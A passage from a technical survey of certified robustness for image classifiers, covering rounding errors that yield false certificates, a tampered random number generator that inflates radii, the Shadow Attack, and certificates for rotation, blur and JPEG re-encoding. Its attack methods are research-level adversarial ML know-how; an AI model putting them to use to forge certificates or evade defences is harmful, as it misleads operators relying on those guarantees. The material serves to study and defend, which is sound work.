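2. For each pixel value, draw a random whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and find the two thresholds it falls between. This gives the noise as a whole number of levels.
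3. Add the noise to the pixel value and cut off extreme results.
4. If a draw lands exactly on a threshold, where its correct value is uncertain, count that copy as a vote against the top class.

One table of thresholds is enough for all pixel values, because the noise around level 100 is the noise around 0 shifted by 100. The chance of any ambiguous draws in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture is less than 0.000004.

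The network that classifies the copies still rounds internally, but the theorem still holds if the network's output for one copy does not depend on earlier copies. With the repair, the one-line classifier gets a radius of 0.6, which is below 0.82.

| Certified accuracy (%) | Standard smoothing | Repaired smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, radius 1.0 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
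| CIFAR-10, σ = 1, radius 2.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5, radius 0.5 | 48.6 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1, radius 2.0 | 21.1 | 21.0 |

On CIFAR-10, standard smoothing and the repaired version never differed by more than one percentage point, and neither was consistently ahead. The repaired version's extra running time depends on whether it reuses its noise. With 100,000 copies per CIFAR-10 picture, standard smoothing took 9.82 seconds. The repaired version took 9.87 seconds when it used the same noise for every picture and 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise each time. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, the corresponding times were 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds.

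Reusing the same noise across images does not change the failure probability for each image, but it makes failures on different images dependent. This is fine for measuring accuracy on a fixed test set. In a deployed system, an attacker who learned the noise could search for an image on which those samples give a wrong result, and the failure probability does not apply to an image chosen this way. Such a system needs to keep its noise secret or draw new noise for each image.

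The fast version also assumes 8-bit input, so it does not apply directly to a picture resized in floating point. Voráček and Hein suggest certifying the nearest image on a grid, then reducing the certified radius by the distance between the two images. On the 8-bit grid, that distance is again about 0.44 for a 224 × 224 picture. A grid with 16 steps per level reduces it to about 0.03 but needs a longer table of thresholds.

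An earlier method, from *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021), also avoids floating point, but its proof is doubtful. It is meant to run smoothing on phones and on chips that handle only whole numbers. It converts the network to 8-bit integers and adds discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole-number values, with probabilities proportional to the height of a bell curve. On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 55.8 seconds instead of 194.4, with similar certified accuracy.

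Their proof replaces Φ⁻¹ with the corresponding function for discrete noise. Voráček and Hein point out that this is a step function, so many vote shares give the same threshold, but the proof treats the match between share and threshold as exact. They could not confirm that the theorem is correct. Voráček and Hein's own method avoids the problem because it rounds ordinary Gaussian noise, to which the original theorem applies.

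### Searching the last decimal places

False certificates also occur in models not designed to fail. Jin and colleagues found them with a method they call rounding search. They move from an image towards the nearest decision boundary by exactly the certified radius. Then they try thousands of nearby changes, each replacing some values with the next floating-point numbers up or down. If the program rounded the radius up even slightly, one of these changes may cross the boundary while staying inside the computed radius.

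The result depends on how one measures the length of a change, because that calculation also involves rounding. In the researchers' weak threat model, an attack counts if ordinary floating-point software computes a length no greater than the radius. In the strong model, it counts only if an upper bound on the true length is no greater than the radius.

| Attack success rate (%) | Weak model | Strong model |
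|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50 | about 5 |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits, highest rate | 23.2 | 0.16 |
| Network with one hidden unit | 2.6 | – |
| Network with 100 hidden units, all weights positive | 60.8 | – |
| Network with 100 hidden units, ordinary training | 15.8 | – |

For linear classifiers, the exact radius is the distance to a flat boundary, so the attack's success rate should be zero. But the attack worked on 44 of 45 classifiers trained on MNIST digits in the weak model, and on 11 in the strong model. In one example, on the 0–255 scale, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a computed length of 333.6087764918924. Success on random classifiers levels off near 50% because a computer is about as likely to round the radius down as up.

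For the networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and measured its distance from the original image. They then ran a verifier, a program that checks whether any change within a given distance alters the label, at exactly that distance. For the ordinarily trained network, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. They ran these tests only in the weak model. For linear classifiers, the attack's success rate differed sharply between the two models, which suggests that many of the successes against networks also come from measuring the change as slightly too short.

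They also reported success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but that result is weaker, and Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They note that the attack counted a different majority in a random sample as a label change and tried up to 1,000 candidates per image, so some would succeed by chance. This explanation fits the reported rates, which fell from 21% with votes of 100 copies to 4.8% with 10,000.

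No fixed safety margin, subtracted from every radius, is large enough for all models, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reaches about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 would not help. The example is extreme, with inputs in the billions and a radius of around 10¹⁷, so the relative error is still tiny.

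They recommend interval arithmetic as the remedy. The program replaces each number with a pair of bounds and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation. The true radius lies between the final bounds, and the program reports the lower one. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models.

### Rounding in Lipschitz-bounded networks

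Interval arithmetic protects the calculation of the radius against rounding errors. The network's scores also contain rounding errors, which can differ between the original image and an altered one.

Rounding errors in the radius calculation alone can produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two weights, one tiny and positive and the other its negative. The network's predicted label changes when the input crosses zero. A certifier by Leino and colleagues rounded the network's Lipschitz constant down to zero, which implies that no change to the input, however large, could alter the label. The paper's certifier, which uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, computed a constant of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

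*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether rounding in the network could still make that new certifier wrong. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how fast scores change, so they might be loose enough to cover the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates in three networks trained in the ordinary way, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search among 8-bit images found none.

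He then altered the networks. In the MNIST network, he added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the resulting contribution in the output layer. The two steps cancel almost exactly in real arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged. In floating point, rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so the scores become about a million times less precise. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now found 24 test images with false certificates at a radius of 0.3.

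A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because a network that rounds, like JPEG, has no finite one. Murray therefore keeps the constant from exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. With m as the computed gap between the top score and a rival's, and L as the Lipschitz constant of that gap, he certifies a radius ε only if, for every rival,

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every image within ε of that image. Both bounds come from going through the network layer by layer and adding each layer's new error to the amplified error from earlier layers.

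| Network and radius | False certificates found after tampering | Images certified (%), network's rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 24 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 204 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 370 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The percentages are for the original networks. The last column uses a second run in double precision to measure the actual sizes of the values and errors, which allows tighter bounds. CIFAR-10 loses the most because the allowance grows with the L2 length of the image, which for CIFAR-10 is about 200 times the certified radius. The new check takes a few milliseconds per image and rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. He tested it on small, fully connected networks in single precision. With 16-bit numbers, it could not certify any image.

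### Tampering with the random numbers

Randomized smoothing also depends on random numbers, which usually come from a deterministic program called a pseudorandom number generator. If the noise it produces is not Gaussian with the stated σ, the radius formula does not apply. For example, if the noise is weaker than stated, the vote is more one-sided and the computed radius is too large.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, modified the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, without changing the classifier. The generator produces 64-bit whole numbers. To turn one into a Gaussian value, NumPy uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the other 55 for the position within the slice. One attack turned negative values into positive ones. Another halved the slice number, which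 moved values closer to zero. Each attack also had a milder version that changed only some of the numbers.

They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes each, then compared the radii for images whose label stayed the same.

| Change to the generator | Images with a radius at least 1.5 times as large (%) | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All noise positive | 28 | 81 times |
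| Some negative values made positive | 9 | 18 times |
| All slice numbers halved | 26 | 41 times |
| Some slice numbers halved | 7 | 6 times |

The factor of 81 reflects a very small original radius. No radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so the original radius for that image must have been below 0.01. Inflation by a factor of 1.5 or 2 is more worrying because it affects many images. In an earlier ImageNet experiment that Dahiya and colleagues cite, attackers found adversarial examples 17% of the time when they could perturb images by up to 1.5 times the true radius, and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

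The attacker needs access to the generator, perhaps through a software library or a cloud provider. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the security company RSA set one of its libraries to use, by default, a generator with a backdoor from the US National Security Agency.

Standard tests can miss the tampering if they get too little data. The US standards institute NIST publishes 15 tests for random bits, three of which need as few as 100 bits. At that length, those three missed the mild attacks. With a million bits, the test that counts ones and zeros caught both, as only about 30% of the sequences passed, compared with the 98% that NIST expects. Checking the finished Gaussian values can also miss an attack. The mildest version of the slice attack passed a standard normality test on 5,000 values at NIST's usual threshold.

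The repair by Voráček and Hein still has this weakness because it assumes access to fair coin tosses. They recommend cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues object that such generators are too slow for many machine-learning tasks, and a secure design does not help if an attacker has replaced the code.

### Smoothing without random numbers

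For 8-bit images, the vote can be calculated exactly instead of sampled. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this for changes measured in L1, the sum of the absolute differences. The method cuts the range of each pixel value at some point and replaces the value with the middle of the piece it falls in, instead of adding noise. With a cut at 150.5, for instance, the values 20 and 100 both become 75.25.

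The cut is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ acts as the noise strength and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A cut above 1 leaves the range whole, and the pixel becomes 0.5 regardless of its original value. Changing a pixel by δᵢ alters what the network receives only if the cut falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that any pixel the network receives changes is at most the sum of these, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Each class's vote share can therefore change by no more than that, and the certified L1 radius is λ times the gap between the top two shares.

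Adding the probabilities this way is valid even if the cuts at different pixels depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore fix a list of offsets in advance and shift all the cuts together by a single number. With 8-bit pixels, only 2λ × 255 shifts exist, so they evaluate every one and get the exact vote shares. At the strongest setting they tested, this takes about 3,100 network runs, or 0.41 seconds, per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.4 seconds for random sampling with 100,000 copies.

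The proof holds for any fixed offsets, so the certificate has no failure probability and a bad random number generator cannot make it false. The method also certifies more images, with a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 36.5% at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 27.1% for the best earlier method.

The guarantee is weak in L2, however. An L1 radius of 4 covers changes of one level each to 1,020 values, but it guarantees an L2 radius of only 4/√3,072, or about 0.07. Levine and Feizi left open whether the method extends to other distances.

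The exact count also assumes that the network always gives the same array the same label. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations across different machines, notes that this often fails in practice. Hardware and software can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An operator who wants an exact certificate therefore has to either fix the order of operations or compute the certificate on the system that will classify the images and confirm that its results repeat.

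## Certificates for rotation, blur, rescaling and re-encoding

Brightening a photograph slightly, tilting it by a degree or shifting it by one pixel changes nearly all of its values but leaves it looking the same. Adding 0.01, about two and a half levels, to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image moves it an L2 distance of 3.88. This exceeds 3.81, the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes. If neighbouring values differ by 0.05 (root mean square), a one-pixel shift moves the image an L2 distance of about 19.

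Certifying larger balls would not solve this. A brightness change of 0.4 has an L2 length of 155, and unrelated photographs can be only about 116 apart, so a ball that large would contain entirely different pictures, which no useful classifier would all label the same. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to L2-type balls for changes of viewpoint in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*.

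A certificate can instead cover a range of values for a transformation's parameter, such as the angle of a rotation. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a transformation with parameter α. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives φ(x, α) the same label as x for every α in the range, for instance from −30° to 30°. It does not cover other changes to the image, even small ones.

The most direct way to get such a certificate is to try every value. A range contains infinitely many angles, but many nearby ones produce the same picture because an image has finitely many pixels with whole-number values. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that for a 299 × 299 image and rotations of up to 2° either way, 95,496 angles cover every case. Their program, VeriVis, needs only a system's outputs, so they could also run it on commercial services.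 Across fifteen vision systems and twelve kinds of requirement, it verified 31.7% of the test images on average. But Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that VeriVis copies the nearest pixel when it rotates an image, and that trying every case becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation.

### The Shadow Attack

An attacker can also obtain a certificate for a wrong label by making large but unobtrusive changes to an image. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes one such method, the Shadow Attack. It sets no limit on the L2 length of the change, but penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average shifts in any colour channel, and changes that differ between red, green and blue. The search therefore favours smooth lightening and darkening.

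To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack must change the vote over noisy copies of an image as well as the label of the single image. It runs the network on 400 noisy copies of the altered image and adjusts the alteration until as many copies as possible get the same wrong label. The least restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image on which the classifier did not abstain.

| Dataset | σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attack images |
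|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images have larger radii on average, but for ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save time, so a full search might find larger radii.

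The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks whose L∞ certificates come from bounds computed layer by layer. At a radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a certified wrong label, while 28% to 29% of ordinary images received a certified correct label.

These certificates are all true. The altered image lies outside the certified ball around the original, and the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image within the stated distance of the altered one. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the label is correct or that the image is unaltered. An operator who automatically accepted images with large radii and sent only the rest to a human reviewer would let many of these attacks through. A certificate for rotation or blur would not stop them either, because it does not cover the shading the attacker adds.

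### Putting the noise on the parameter

*TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing to a transformation's parameters. The method depends on whether the transformation composes, meaning that applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Brightness changes compose, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel value is the same as adding 0.3.

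For brightness, the system copies the image with random brightness shifts and takes a vote on the copies' labels. If an attacker brightens the image by b, the random shifts are centred on b instead of zero but otherwise unchanged. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the brightness shift, which is a single number, and gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in units of brightness. With σ = 0.4, a label needs only about 84% of the votes to hold for every shift of up to 0.4, even though a shift of 0.4 has an L2 length of 155.

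Gaussian blur also composes, because the squared radii of the two blurs add up. A blur cannot be negative, so Li and colleagues draw random amounts from an exponential distribution. If those amounts have mean μ, the label is constant for all added blur up to a squared radius of

μ · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

With μ = 10 and 99% of the votes, this comes to 39, or a blur radius of about 6.3 pixels. If the upload is already blurred, the guarantee covering the sharp original is much weaker, because the original is not a further blurring of the upload. Comparing the same two distributions in reverse covers a squared radius of at most μ · ln 2, which is 6.9 here, even when the vote is unanimous.

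| Change to a 224 × 224 ImageNet image | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary network under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±0.4 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Blur, radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Brightness up to ±0.4 and contrast up to ±40% | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast, smaller ranges | 32.8 | 4.0 |

The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly. For brightness, the certified network comes within five points of that figure, while its certificates cover changes that make the ordinary network misclassify most images.

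These certificates assume that pixel values can go below 0 or above 1. Image files clip values at those limits, so brightness changes no longer compose, because darkening an overexposed picture does not restore the lost detail. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) addresses a related problem for gamma correction, which raises each value to a power. Applying two gamma corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, so the method multiplies the exponent by random noise. It also accounts for the errors from storing the result with limited colour depth.

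### Rotation and rescaling

Rotating a digital image twice by 15° gives a different result from rotating it once by 30°, even though the two are geometrically equivalent. Rotated positions fall between the original pixels, so the software has to interpolate, and each rotation blends the pixels again. Enlarging or shrinking the content of an image causes the same problem. For these transformations, TSS combines a grid of parameter values with ordinary L2 certificates.

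1. Black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because rotation moves the corners in and out of the picture.
2. Rotate the image to each angle on a grid that covers the range.
3. Compute a bound M on how far, in L2, the image at any angle in the range can be from the image at the nearest grid angle.
4. Certify each grid image by ordinary smoothing, with Gaussian noise on the pixels.
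5. If all grid images get the same label and every radius exceeds M, certify the whole range.

The certificate is valid because every rotated image lies within M of some grid image, and therefore inside its certified ball.

The third step needs a proof because the distance could peak between two tested angles. The program measures the squared distance at many intermediate angles and adds an allowance for the gaps that remain. It derives this allowance from a Lipschitz constant, which it calculates from how far each pixel travels and how much the colours vary along its path. The intermediate angles do not need votes, so they take little time. On CIFAR-10, with 556 grid angles and 200 intermediate angles per gap, computing M took less than two seconds per image on average.

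The votes take longer. An ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds, even though the program stops sampling a grid image once its radius is large enough and stops checking the range at the first grid image that fails.

| σ of the pixel noise, ImageNet | Rotation within ±30°: accuracy without attack / certified (%) | Scaling within ±30%: accuracy without attack / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
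| 0.25 | 55.6 / 9.8 | 58.8 / 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 46.2 / 30.4 | 50.8 / 26.4 |
| 1.00 | 32.2 / 20.0 | 33.8 / 17.4 |

The 30.4% for rotation was the first substantial result on full ImageNet that covered every angle in the range. Smoothing provided this proof but little or no extra accuracy against the attacks that Li and colleagues tried. When an attacker chose the angle, the ordinary network, which had 74.4% accuracy on unaltered images, still got 37.0% right, compared with 37.8% for the smoothed network. For scaling, the ordinary network did better under attack, with 49.8% compared with the smoothed network's 36.4%.

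These results apply to rotations of the cropped 224 × 224 image. Tilting the phone picture before uploading it also changes the input to the resize and crop. The same proof would work if φ included every step from the tilted upload to the model input, but the operator would need a new bound M for those steps. If the software also rounds the resized picture to whole levels, M grows by up to 0.76. Li and colleagues tested rotation and brightness together with an extra L2 change of up to 0.05 and certified 26.6% of ImageNet images. That allowance is too small to cover rounding, which typically changes a 224 × 224 image by 0.44 in L2.

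### When the image arrives already rotated

The rotation certificate starts from the upright original, but a deployed system receives a picture that someone may already have tilted. The starting image doesn't matter for L2 distance, which is symmetric, but it matters for rotation. Interpolation and rounding alter the picture, so turning the upload back by the same angle does not restore the original. The original may therefore not be among the rotations that a certificate for the upload covers.

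Fischer and colleagues put noise on the angle and then deal with the interpolation error separately. Let T_β be rotation by β followed by interpolation, and suppose that

‖T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x)‖ ≤ E

for the angles that matter. If a classifier has a certified L2 radius of at least E around each rotated image, it gives both versions the same label, and rotations compose as far as the labels are concerned. The system therefore takes an outer vote over random angles, and each of those votes is the result of an inner vote over pixel noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on where E comes from.

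Their heuristic defence ignores the interpolation error and skips the inner vote, so it gives no robustness guarantee. When an attacker tried 100 random angles within ±30° and kept the most damaging one, the defence raised accuracy from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet, without retraining the networks.

The distributional defence estimates E from training images. Its guarantee holds for at least 99% of images from the same source, but the operator cannot tell whether a particular upload is an exception. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 56%, with a median certified angle of 25°. On ImageNet, computing the worst error over all angles was too slow, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. The ImageNet guarantee therefore covers only attackers who rotate at random. Certified accuracy was 23%, with a median angle of 16°. For a ten-class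 version of ImageNet, the paper's introduction reports a certified accuracy of 73% for rotations up to ±30°, but a quarter of the certified angles were about 12° or less.

The individual defence gives a guarantee for the image the system receives. The program uses this rotated image to calculate lower and upper limits for each pixel of any original that could have produced it. It then bounds the interpolation error (E) for all those originals at once. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, the system labelled 98% of attacked images correctly and certified 76% of those, in about 46 seconds each. Fischer and colleagues report this guarantee only for MNIST. The pixel limits can be so loose that the bound E is too large to be useful.

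### Certificates without sampling

Aircraft makers want guarantees with no failure probability. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It splits a range of rotation angles into short intervals and, within each, bounds every pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It fits the lines to a few sampled angles, then moves them outwards by a margin derived from a Lipschitz bound so that they also hold between the samples. A verifier carries these limits through the network and checks that the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest.

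Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations within ±10°, using a network with 74% accuracy on unmodified images. It took 1.9 seconds per image, while the earlier tool it builds on took about 2,390 seconds on a CPU. TSS certified 70.6% of 500 images for the same range, using a different network. On Tiny-ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images for rotations within ±5°.

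Durand and colleagues extend this approach to camera movements for flat subjects such as road signs and runways. They tested a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible and that had no robustness training. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Certification can fail even when no camera movement changes the label, because the limits also include images that no camera movement would produce. Splitting the range into smaller intervals can increase the share of images certified. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of digits for rotations within ±30° using 6° intervals and 98% using 1° intervals. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends verification to scenes where several objects change at once.

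### Checking every encoder setting

Trying every value is practical for re-encoding. A typical JPEG encoder has quality settings from 1 to 100, so a known encoder can turn one image into at most 100 versions. If the operator can produce and classify each version, it doesn't matter that JPEG usually moves a photograph farther than any certified radius and has no Lipschitz constant. Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for JPEG settings. The following procedure is derived here, and its closest published precedent is VeriVis.

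1. Fix the encoder, the decoder, their versions and the colour settings.
2. Compress the original at each quality setting and decode the result.
3. Add the unaltered image to the list, and put all 101 images through the same resizing, cropping and scaling as in the deployed system.
4. Classify each one and compute its certified radius.
5. If all the labels agree, report that label and the smallest radius, r.

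The label then holds for every quality setting, even if someone changes the model input by less than r after the re-encoding. The resizing method and its rounding need no separate argument because each image on the list has already gone through them.

The first step matters because the same quality setting can give different quantization tables in different software. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026), which recompresses images to look for signs of tampering, reports that its measurements repeat exactly when the library versions are identical.

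A Lipschitz-bounded network needs 101 runs for this certificate. Smoothing needs 101 votes, each of which can go wrong. To keep the total failure probability at 0.1%, the operator can divide it equally among the votes, allowing about 0.001% for each. This reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.84 when σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy samples in a vote are classified the same way.

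The division is necessary only if the operator also relies on the separate radii for individual settings. If the combined claim, that all versions share a label with a radius of at least r, is false, then it is false for some particular version. The procedure would report the false claim only if it overestimated that version's radius, which happens with probability at most 0.1% even without the division.

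At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, full votes on all 101 versions would take about three hours. An operator who needs only the label can stop each vote after 17 network runs if they all agree, since that is enough to show that the label has more than half the probability, even at the stricter failure rate. This takes 1,717 runs for the whole list but gives radii close to zero. The grid idea from TSS can also save votes. The operator has all the versions and can measure the distances between them exactly, so a version inside another's certified ball needs no vote of its own.

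The list grows quickly when less is known about the encoding.

| What may happen to the image | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| One known encoder, any of 100 settings | 100 |
| The same, with three colour settings and two decoders | 600 |
| Two rounds, any setting each time | 10,000 |
| Three rounds, any setting each time | 1,000,000 |
| One round with arbitrary 8-bit quantization tables | about 10³⁰⁸ |

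Trying every case is therefore infeasible when the encoder is unknown, and *A Robust Image Forensic Framework Utilizing Multi-Colorspace Enriched Vision Transformer* (2023) notes that online platforms compress images in different ways. Repeated re-encoding is manageable if the operator knows the sequence of settings. For greyscale images, Si and Lyu proved that repeating one fixed setting eventually stops changing the picture, so the list of results to check is also finite.

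The procedure also needs the original image. A platform can run it before compressing an upload, but someone who receives only the compressed file cannot list all the originals it might have come from.

An attacker who alters the image before the encoder runs is a more serious problem, because every version on the list then changes, possibly by more than r. JPEG does not stop such an attacker at any quality setting. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), a ResNet-50 had only about 20% accuracy even at the best settings when attackers accounted for the compression and changed pixel values by up to 8/255.

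A system that compresses images itself can defend against this attacker by adding the noise before compression and taking a separate vote for each quality setting. If all 100 settings give the same label, that label is certified against any change to the upload smaller than the smallest of the 100 radii, whichever setting the system uses. This takes 100 full votes per image.
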